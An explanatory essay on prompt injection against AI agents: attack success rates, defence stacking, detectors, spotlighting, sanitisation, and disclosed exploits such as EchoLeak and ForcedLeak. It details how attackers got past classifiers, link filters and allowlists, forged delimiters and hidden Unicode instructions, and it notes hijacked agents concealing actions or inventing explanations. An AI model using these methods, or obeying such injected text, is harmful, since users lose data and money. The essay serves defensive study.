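The main reason for the gap is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with chance p in one scenario and with a different chance in another. After k attempts, the average success rate is

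1 − the average of (1 − p)^k over all scenarios.

This is lower than the formula gives for the average p, unless every scenario has the same p. Once an attacker has broken an easy scenario, further successes there don't raise the share of scenarios broken. Only the difficult scenarios remain, where each attempt is much less likely to succeed than average.

An example with two groups of scenarios gives almost the same curve as the ART results. In this example, half the scenarios are weak, with a 9.1% chance that each attempt succeeds, and half are strong, with a 0.3% chance. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%.

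| Attempts | Weak half | Strong half | Average | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 61% | 3% | 32% | 33.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 26% | 63% | 63% |

The two rates are invented to fit, and many other mixtures would fit as well. But the example shows why the slower rise doesn't protect some users. On a task in the weak half, the attacker's chance of success rises as the formula predicts, and by the hundredth attempt the attacker has almost certainly succeeded. The average stays at 63% only because other people's tasks are harder to attack. An attacker who can choose which tasks to target will choose the weak ones.

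Opus 5's computer-use results show the same concentration directly. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. Each of the 14 scenarios had 200 attempts, but all the successes were in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have reached about nine scenarios.

The public competition provides similar evidence. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30. The comparison is rough because contestants could choose which scenarios to focus on, but a shortfall this large suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

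Dziemian and colleagues also found that the total number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Contestants did not run out of working attacks, but on the whole their success rate did not rise steadily. The totals include repeated successes in the same scenarios, so they can keep growing even after contestants stop breaking new scenarios.

### The hardest cases and the long run

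How far success rises over hundreds or thousands of attempts depends on the most difficult scenarios. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out this relationship in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from jailbreaks and mathematics problems. The jailbreak data covered 159 harmful prompts, each tried many times against several models.

On each individual prompt, the results followed the formula: every further attempt reduced the remaining chance of failure by the same factor. The average over all the prompts instead followed a power law. If S is the average success rate after k attempts, then

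−ln S ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for the model and the test. When S is close to 1, −ln S is approximately the share of prompts that still resist. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides that share by the same number, 10^b. If b is 0.5, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reduce it to a tenth.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a law appears when enough prompts have a very small chance of success per attempt. More exactly, the density of prompts with chance p must behave like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, did not follow the law, but its results support the explanation. The attacker broke it on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts, and the attacker's average success rate rose faster than a power law.

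These were jailbreaks, and the ART series for Opus 4.5 has only three points, too few to establish whether injections follow the same law. The choice of curve matters for longer campaigns. If the rise between 10 and 100 attempts continued as a power law, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once in about 82% of cases. The two-group example, which fits the three points about equally well, gives 98%.

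A tester could narrow this down without making thousands of attempts in every scenario. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of single-attempt success rates and used it to forecast success over many attempts. In simulated data, this matched the accuracy of a direct fit with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computing. If developers published the success rate for each scenario instead of one average, outsiders could make such a forecast for prompt injection.

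### Practising out of the victim's sight

All these tests let the attacker try repeatedly. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent and are more likely to be detected with every further attempt. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

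An attacker who practises on their own copy of the assistant avoids part of this problem, because the victim receives only a text that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. At the contest's 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to find a working text, but that text would then have a roughly even chance of working the next time it was used in the same scenario.

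The victim's assistant won't match the practice copy exactly, but some attacks carry over with little change. One contestant's template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes of wording, it produced 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine of the models.

Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a model that anyone can download, succeeded 25–64% of the time on other weak models but never on Opus 4.5. Some of this transfer may come from contestants adapting texts that they had seen work elsewhere. Practising on a free model appears to be poor preparation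 for attacking a strong one, so the attacker has to practise on the commercial product, where its developer may be watching.

Saved attacks also become less effective when developers release new models. The same collection succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models. An ordinary criminal would not do this, but their unused attacks can still fail after an update that targeted someone else's similar attack.

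An attacker can also target many people at once, instead of one person repeatedly, by planting malicious text on a public web page. No individual user sees a suspicious series of failures, and the attacker doesn't need feedback if a successful attack sends them a payment or a stolen password. This works for an attacker who will accept any victim, but it is much less useful against a particular finance director, whose AI assistant may never open the page.

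### The intruder's dilemma

Security specialists call the defender's side of the asymmetry the defender's dilemma. Bejtlich (2009) replied in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that intruders have a similar problem, because the defender needs to notice only one sign of their presence to start responding. An attack that spreads to more systems leaves more signs, so someone is more likely to notice it.

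In *Incident Detection Paradigms*, Bejtlich (2009) called it defeatist to think that detecting network intruders is futile, since they generally can't stay perfectly hidden forever. An attacker who sends repeated injections has the same difficulty, because each failure may leave evidence, such as a strange email, a blocked tool call or an odd reply.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each attempt succeeds unnoticed with chance p, alerts the defender with chance d, and otherwise has no effect. Suppose also that an alert ends the campaign. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

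p / (p + d).

With p at 0.5%, the result depends heavily on d:

| Chance that an attempt alerts the defender | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 9% |

Without detection, the attacker would succeed eventually. A defender who can't reduce p further can therefore still gain a lot by raising d, provided that an alert stops the attacker.

That condition often fails for prompt injection. An intruder inside a network has access to lose, but someone who sends injections by email can open a new account and continue. To end the campaign, the defender has to recognise that the next text comes from the same person, or fix the weakness before it arrives. A company that runs assistants for a million people can do this more easily than any one of its customers, because it can see similar texts arriving in many accounts.

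The alert can also come too late. Noticing the theft of a tax return a minute afterwards doesn't undo it. The intruder's dilemma therefore matters most for attacks that need time, such as those that plant instructions in an agent's memory and wait, and least for a single email that triggers a single payment.

Bejtlich adds that detection depends on how much the defender can see, which the security team often doesn't control. An agent's users usually see only its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues argue that records of an agent's tool calls and reasoning are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

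The results suggest how often the reply alone might reveal an attack. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the requirements for concealment, and any others the scenario set, in only 24% of cases, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even though contestants were trying to hide their attacks, many hijackings of either model left something that an attentive user might have spotted. But the judge knew what to look for, unlike a user skimming a summary of twelve emails.

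### Injections on the public web

Laboratory tests measure what a determined attacker could achieve. To find out what attackers are trying, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that records two to three billion web pages a month. It first selected pages containing familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified each suspicious passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. These checks were needed because most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them articles about prompt injection.

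Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI-written answers, notes meant to improve a summary of the page, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One attempt to keep agents away sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work and found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

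Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no count, so the increase could be from a small base.

The security company Forcepoint found more direct attempts to make money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one page contained full details of a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents able to make payments. Another tried to steer payments to a donation link. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

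Both searches relied on recognisable phrases, so they were most likely to find crude attacks. The texts that beat detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually looked like a normal part of the user's task, so a search for orders to ignore instructions would miss them. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, everything behind a login, and private email, where an attacker would write to a chosen victim. The scans are therefore reasonable evidence that many injections on open web pages are crude, but weak evidence about how often skilled attackers target particular people.

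Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication. It reasons that hijacking agents is becoming more rewarding because they can do more, and easier because attackers can use agents of their own to automate the work. Forcepoint may have found an early step in that direction, a widely distributed text that appeared to do no serious harm itself but may have been meant to identify which AI systems would obey it. If so, the attackers had a way to get feedback from strangers' agents before risking a more valuable attack.

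## Do several layers of defence fail separately or together?

Developers seldom rely on a single defence. They may train the model to resist injections, put a detector in front of it and restrict where data can go. An attack has to get past every layer, so an extra layer helps to the extent that it catches attacks the others miss.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that three defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

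0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that an attack that passes one defence has an 80% chance of passing each of the next. The share is then

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

That is 64 times as many successful attacks, even though each defence may still catch 90% of attacks when tested alone. The second and third layers together stop only about a third of what the first one lets through. Three such defences could together stop every attack, or they could all miss the same attacks and be no better than one.

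Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that examine the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When ρ is zero, only the simple product remains. In the example, ρ between the first two defences is about 0.78, so together they miss 8% of attacks instead of 1%. A buyer who knows only the detection rate of each product can't work out the strength of the stack, because ρ comes only from testing the products on the same attacks.

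### Why defences miss the same attacks

Some attacks are hard for any defence to recognise. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used texts resembling ordinary office work to break all four detectors they tested. Detectors may also share training data, because good collections of real injections are scarce and developers probably draw on the same few.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that two strong detectors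 from different vendors may provide less variety than they seem to.

Forecasting experiments show how much correlated errors can reduce the benefit of combining models. The average of n forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of identical models had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were only as accurate as about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. Part of this correlation would exist between any forecasters, because they all get surprising events wrong. A well-disguised email could similarly get past every detector in a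 set.

An attacker who tests texts against all the layers at once makes them more likely to fail together, because he keeps only the texts that pass every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with jailbreaks. They put seven defences around Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023, and ran an automated search against each defence alone and then against several together.

| Defences | Harmful requests on which the attack succeeded |
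|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker defences | 65% |
| All six weaker defences, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six weaker defences, measured | 57% |
| The strongest defence alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

The six weaker defences together did somewhat better than the best of them alone, but the gain was less than half of what was predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of defences, and no pair did better than its stronger member. The strongest defence, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, provided nearly all of the protection in the full stack.

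The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model without defences. The expected rate, based on tests of each defence alone, was 60%. Most of the weaker defences barely affected this attack even on their own, so the experiment mainly shows that combining weak defences produces a weak stack. It is less informative about stacks in which every layer works.

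### How EchoLeak got past five controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. In June 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability through which one email could make Copilot leak private data without anyone clicking on anything.

Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. When an employee asked Copilot about an everyday subject, it retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine documents. The email was long and covered many subjects, which made retrieval more likely. Its instructions made Copilot put sensitive information into a web address, and opening that address would send the information to the attacker. The attack had to get past five Microsoft controls.

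| Control | What it was for | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keeping injections away from the model | The email appeared to instruct a human employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Taking outside links out of Copilot's answers | The software missed some ways of writing a link |
| Image removal | Taking outside images out of the answers | The software had the same gap for images, which a browser loads without a click |
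| Content security policy | Letting the browser load images only from listed sites | A listed Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request |
| Source references | Showing the user which documents Copilot had used | The email asked its reader never to refer to it, and Copilot complied |

These five defences were not independent. Link removal and image removal had the same flaw, so an attacker who found it could get past both. The source references depended on the model behaving as intended, but it was already following the attacker's instructions. Any check that depends on the model in this way adds no protection once an attacker controls it.

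The attack also got past the three remaining defences (the classifier, the removal software and the browser's list of sites), although they work in different ways and failed for unrelated reasons. The researchers solved the problems one at a time. Their first version needed the user to click a link. They replaced the link with an image, which needed no click, but the browser blocked it. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, avoided the block but required the user to accept an invitation. Finally, they found a route through Microsoft Teams that required nothing from the user.

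Multiplying miss rates would have been misleading here even if the failures had been uncorrelated across ordinary attacks. The product is the chance that a text written without knowledge of the defences passes them all. An attacker who can work on each control in turn can get through if each has a flaw he can find. Using different kinds of control still slows him down, because he has to search for a new flaw in each.

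Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and said it knew of no customers who had been attacked through it. Less than a year earlier, in July 2024, the company had fixed a related leak, which researchers had found in February. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how, in that earlier attack, a phishing email could make Copilot hide inbox data in a link, which the user then had to click.

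A control also helps only if the attack has to pass through it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the tool to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's browser and company machines might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

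### ForcedLeak and the expired address

In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a similar attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The attacker put instructions in the description box of a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to handle the enquiry, the agent also collected customer data and sent it out in the address of an image.

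Salesforce had a list of trusted sites to prevent this, but one domain on it had expired. O'Reilly reports that the researchers registered it for about five dollars, after which the data passed every control as normal traffic to a trusted site. According to Salesforce Ben, Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the list.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce began restricting its agents' output to trusted addresses on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) adds that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain.

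In both attacks, the browser enforced the list exactly as written, and nothing in an email could have changed that. But an entry on the list is only a name, and the owner of that name or the services behind it can change. OpenAI's Safe Url avoids such a list partly for a similar reason. Salesforce's new restriction also depends on someone continuing to check that each entry still belongs to the organisation Salesforce meant to trust.

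### Microsoft's contest with stacked defences

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak show that attackers can defeat a stack of defences, but not how often such attacks fail. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which Microsoft and its partners collected evidence on this. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases.

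Contestants sent an email to a simulated assistant whose user had asked it either to summarise recent mail or to give information about a project or budget. The email had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In one version of the task, that message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email. Contestants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps of each attempt had worked, but could not read the assistant's replies. They were not penalised for failed attempts.

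The contest used four kinds of defence, alone and together. Spotlighting marked the emails as data. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, classified the text. A second language model, used as a judge, looked for injections. TaskTracker compared a model's internal activity before and after it read the emails, to detect whether the model had drifted from the user's task.

The fairest comparison comes from the profit-forecast task with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because Abdelnabi and colleagues give results for each defence there.

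| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% |
| All together | 16.6% |

Stacking the four defences roughly halved the share of teams that succeeded, compared with the best single defence. If the chances of beating each defence had been independent, only about 4% of the teams would have beaten all four. More did, as expected, because a skilled team is good at beating all of them. The percentages cover only the teams that tried each version.

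In the second phase, Microsoft strengthened the defences. No team beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini, but three beat it on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, when the user asked for a summary of two emails. The organisers had changed several things at once, including adding a blocklist that stopped rewordings of earlier attacks, and the second phase drew about a quarter as many submissions as the first, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from stacking.

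Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on all 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its mail tool. Because the attacks were the same for every detector, the published rates can be used to calculate how much the detectors' failures overlapped. The two versions of TaskTracker below read the internal activity of different Microsoft models.

| Pair of detectors | Both missed | Expected if independent | Correlation |
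|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 0.07 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 7.6% | 4.7% | 0.18 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 7.3% | 2.8% | 0.32 |

The two TaskTrackers missed the same attacks more than twice as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. The text classifier's failures overlapped much less with theirs. The strength of each detector also mattered: the judge alone missed 0.6% of attacks, while the other three combined missed 4.4%. All four combined missed 0.2%.

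That ranking changed on attacks from the second phase, where the judge's miss rate rose to 3.5% and that of TaskTracker on Phi-4 fell from 11.9% to 0.2%. A developer who had kept only the best detector from the first phase would have missed more attacks in the second than with TaskTracker. This is a good reason to run more than one detector, even when one looks far better.

False alarms also add up. No single detector flagged more than 5.7% of 1,000 real business emails, but together they flagged 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that rate too high for real use without further adjustment. If errors were independent across messages, a mail assistant that reads twelve legitimate messages each morning would have at least one blocked on about 72% of mornings.

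### Controls of different kinds

A trained model, a detector and a rule on outgoing data respond to different features of an attack. Training affects whether the model obeys a text, the detector classifies the text, and the rule checks only where the data is going. Better wording may get past both the model and the detector, but it can't put the attacker's server on a list of permitted sites. To get past such a list, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak each had to exploit a flaw outside the model, whereas one well-disguised email might get past three detectors at once.

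The contest also suggests that beating one kind of defence can make another harder to beat. In the first phase, about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged made the assistant call the mail tool, compared with 4% of those that passed. Detectors often flagged instructions that were plain enough for the model to follow. Part of the gap arises because contestants also sent harmless texts to probe the detectors.

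Layers make attackers work harder even when they eventually fail. Teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. Anthropic's results with auto mode, which checks both incoming content and outgoing tool calls, also suggest that controls at different points can add a lot of protection to a model that has poor resistance of its own.

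Developers can lose part of this benefit by connecting the layers. *LivePI* (2026) pairs a detector with a rule on tool calls, because the rule acts only after the model has read the text, when an injection may already have altered its plan or answer. But the rule uses the detector's findings, so an injection that the detector misses may weaken both layers. O'Reilly objects to using a second language model to approve actions because it can be fooled in the same way as the first. The judge's results in the contest show that a second model can still catch most attacks, but they don't show that it fails independently of the agent.

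Controls may also work well together because each covers a different route, with little overlap. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested four controls for groups of agents: signatures on messages between agents, a filter on tool results, limited privileges, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Together they cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But a signature does not stop an injection that the filter misses in a tool result, and the attacks that still succeeded included injections in forms that the filter did not recognise. For most routes, the defender still had only one main control, with monitoring as a backup.

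*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two defences against static attacks on two small open models. One defence combined spotlighting with a detector. The other was a monitor, ordinary code that checks each tool call against the user's request. With the smaller model, 12% of attacks succeeded against spotlighting and the detector, and 1.3% against the monitor. With the larger model, the figures were 0% and 7.7%, so neither defence was better for both models.

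Aljumaily and colleagues tested spotlighting, a detector and a monitor in a simulation. A single disguised injection succeeded 6.6% of the time against spotlighting and the detector, about 4% against the monitor alone, and 0.3% against all three. The simulation treats whether the model obeys and whether the monitor allows the call as independent, which partly explains the low combined rate. When they assumed instead that the attacker fully controlled the model, spotlighting and the detector stopped nothing. Attacks then succeeded in 23% of cases whether the monitor worked alone or with the other two, though none of these attacks did severe harm. Adding spotlighting and the detector to the monitor also reduced the share of honest tasks completed from 98% to 93%.

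## Can untrusted content be cleaned before the agent reads it?

Sanitisation software alters an email before the agent reads it, whereas a detector either blocks the email or passes it on unchanged. The software can remove parts of the email, mark the whole text as untrusted, or reduce it to a few simple values. The mail assistant might then read a stranger's question about an invoice without the request hidden below it. Removal works only if the software can find the attack, marking works only if the model doesn't follow instructions in marked text, and reducing an email to values discards most of its content.

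### Hidden text

Hidden text is the easiest part of an attack to remove, because software can find it without interpreting it. White letters on a white background, comments in a web page's code, document metadata and invisible characters all follow known technical patterns, so fixed rules can delete them.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard for computer text, includes characters that take up no space on a screen. In one of the paper's two encodings, two of these characters stand for 0 and 1, so a twelve-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters. Graves hid a wrong answer in each trivia question and collected 8,308 replies. Without tools or hints, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With tools alone, the rate was 0–11%. When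 the models had both a tool for running code and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible gave the hidden answer 98–100% of the time, but an attacker who plants text usually can't add such an explanation to the developer's instructions.

Even this kind of deletion can damage legitimate text, because some Indian scripts and compound emoji need the same invisible characters. Graves therefore recommends deleting only the patterns that encode messages. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version, logging what the cleaner removed, and raising an alert if it removed hidden characters. The hidden characters then help to expose the attack, since an ordinary invoice is unlikely to contain 96 of them in a row.

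But if a cleaner removes white text, an attacker can write the same request in black at the bottom of a long email. The user could see it there, but she asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to read her mail. A cleaner that removes only hidden text would also have nothing to delete from a message like the one in EchoLeak, which seemed to instruct a human employee.

### Orders and claims

Some cleaners try to remove the injected instruction itself. *CommandSans* (2025) presents one that deletes the words in a tool result that it classifies as instructions. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 8.6% to 4.3% on one set of attacks and from 3.5% to 1.1% on another. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a cleaner for the descriptions that come with an agent's tools. When a description contains a command to run a malicious tool first, the cleaner rewrites the command as a neutral statement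 of what the tool does.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) cleans untrusted content with fixed rules and no model. The rules delete forged conversation turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. One rule targets the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, so good results against that attack are weak evidence that the cleaner would work on attacks worded differently.

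These cleaners have the same difficulty as a detector, although a mistake may ruin only a sentence instead of a whole message. If Anna's email asks for figures by Friday, a cleaner that deletes the request removes the main thing the summary should mention. An attacker also may not need to give an instruction. The statement "Our bank details have changed" can redirect a payment when the user has already asked the agent to pay the bill. Lim and colleagues wrote a rule for that claim, but a developer can't foresee every false claim that might matter.

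*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes software that removes all untrusted text instead of judging whether it is safe. The software uses a page's structure to find the parts that outsiders wrote and replaces each with a placeholder, labelled "review" or "user comment" where possible. Because the agent never reads the attacker's text, no rewording can help the attacker, but the agent also can't summarise the reviews.

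### Spotlighting

Marking keeps all the outside text but changes its form so that a model can tell where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In the instructions, the developer explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in that text. The team tried three forms of marking.

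| Form | What the software does | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Puts a symbol before and after the text | Keep treating everything between the symbols as data |
| Interleaved marks | Puts a symbol in place of every space | Read past the symbols and treat the marked words as data |
| Encoding | Converts the text to a code such as base64, which looks like gibberish | Decode the text and work on it without obeying it |

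Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an injected instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, followed the instruction about 60% of the time when asked for a summary. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, interleaved marks reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the summary, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

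Interleaved marks did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding the text reduced its performance sharply, so it may have resisted some encoded injections only because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 decoded the text well, and Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

They also described ways to bypass their own defence. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in his text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the document. If the software adds marks only where there were spaces, an attack written without spaces goes unmarked. If the defence encodes documents with a simple letter-substitution code, an attacker can write text that becomes plain English once encoded.

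Spotlighting makes the mark on untrusted text hard to forge by choosing a new random one for each request. If the mark has five characters from a set of 30, there are 30^5 (about 24 million) possibilities, so the attacker has almost no chance of forging it. But the model can still follow an instruction inside correctly marked text, which is why Spotlighting could do well in 2024 and still fail against the search attack of Nasr and colleagues.

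*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that when Google inserted marks every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body, they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections. If so, the marks would probably do less to weaken an injection phrased as a polite business request that contains no such phrase.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Giving the tones their own frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people still made free long-distance calls by imitating the tones. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues think Spotlighting is like the separate frequencies, and they see no straightforward way to give current language models a separate channel.

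### Reducing a document to a value

A developer can create a narrow, separate channel outside the model. In the dual-model design, the privileged model may read the quarantined model's answer only if software can verify it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) makes wide use of such answers. Each can be a number, a true-or-false value, or a label from a list the developer wrote in advance, and software rejects anything else.

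Suppose the list has k labels. Whatever the attacker writes, the agent receives one of the k, so the answer carries at most

log₂(k) bits

of information. One of the agents that Jacob and colleagues built arranges meetings by email, and its quarantined model reports which times the other person suggested. A week has 63 one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so each suggestion carries at most log₂(63), or about 6, bits. Fifty tokens of free text, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry 50 × log₂(100,000), or about 830.

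A developer can check what the agent does with each of 63 slots, which would be impossible with 10^250 possible texts. The limit also holds against an attacker who adapts, because even if he rewrites his email a thousand times, each version will still produce one of the same slots.

The developer also has to limit the length of the answer. A list of m labels, each chosen from k options, can carry m × log₂(k) bits, and a long enough list could spell out a sentence. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. A whole number needs a limited range too, because a computer can store any text as one very large number. A day of the year is safer because it carries only about 8.5 bits.

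They compared three agents with and without this defence:

| Agent | Tasks completed, before and after | Attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The attacks were fixed and fairly crude, so, as with CaMeL, the design is better evidence than the zeros.

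How much usefulness the agent loses depends on how much of the task fits into values. For the shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent needs little more to choose a product. For the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model passes on a category of bug, some file numbers and some line numbers, which leaves out the user's explanation of what went wrong. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on these values. A summary or a translation can't fit into such values, but the software can show the quarantined model's text to the user without letting the agent read it.

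The values can also be false. A malicious review may cause the quarantined model to score a good product at zero. The shopping agent uses the median score, so a single review has little effect, but someone who writes most of the reviews can control the result. Sometimes a false value gains the attacker nothing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker who could get a malicious file counted as an invoice could instead supply a real invoice. But if the agent pays whatever the quarantined model labels "approved", a single false label is enough to lose the money. Jacob and colleagues accept that their method doesn't stop misinformation, which they say is arguably a different kind of attack.

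### Agent data injection

In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft showed that an attacker can manipulate an agent with false information alone. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes attacks that forge facts agents rely on, such as an email's sender or a button's identifier. The injected text didn't tell the agent to abandon its task, and the agent carried on with the user's request using the forged facts.

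The attack works because a tool's result can mix trusted and untrusted data. When the mail assistant fetches a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the attacker supplies the body. The attacker can format part of the body to look like a second message, with any sender's address he chooses. The software still treats this as one email from the attacker, but the model may read it as two and take the second to be from Alice.

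Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions on products in use:

- **A false button.** A web agent's page reader gives each element a number, which the agent uses to click on it. The attacker posts a product review that imitates a "Read More" button but gives the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent tries to read more of them and buys the product. This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.
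- **A false author.** A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A stranger's comment contains what looks like another comment, from the maintainer, with a command to run. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.
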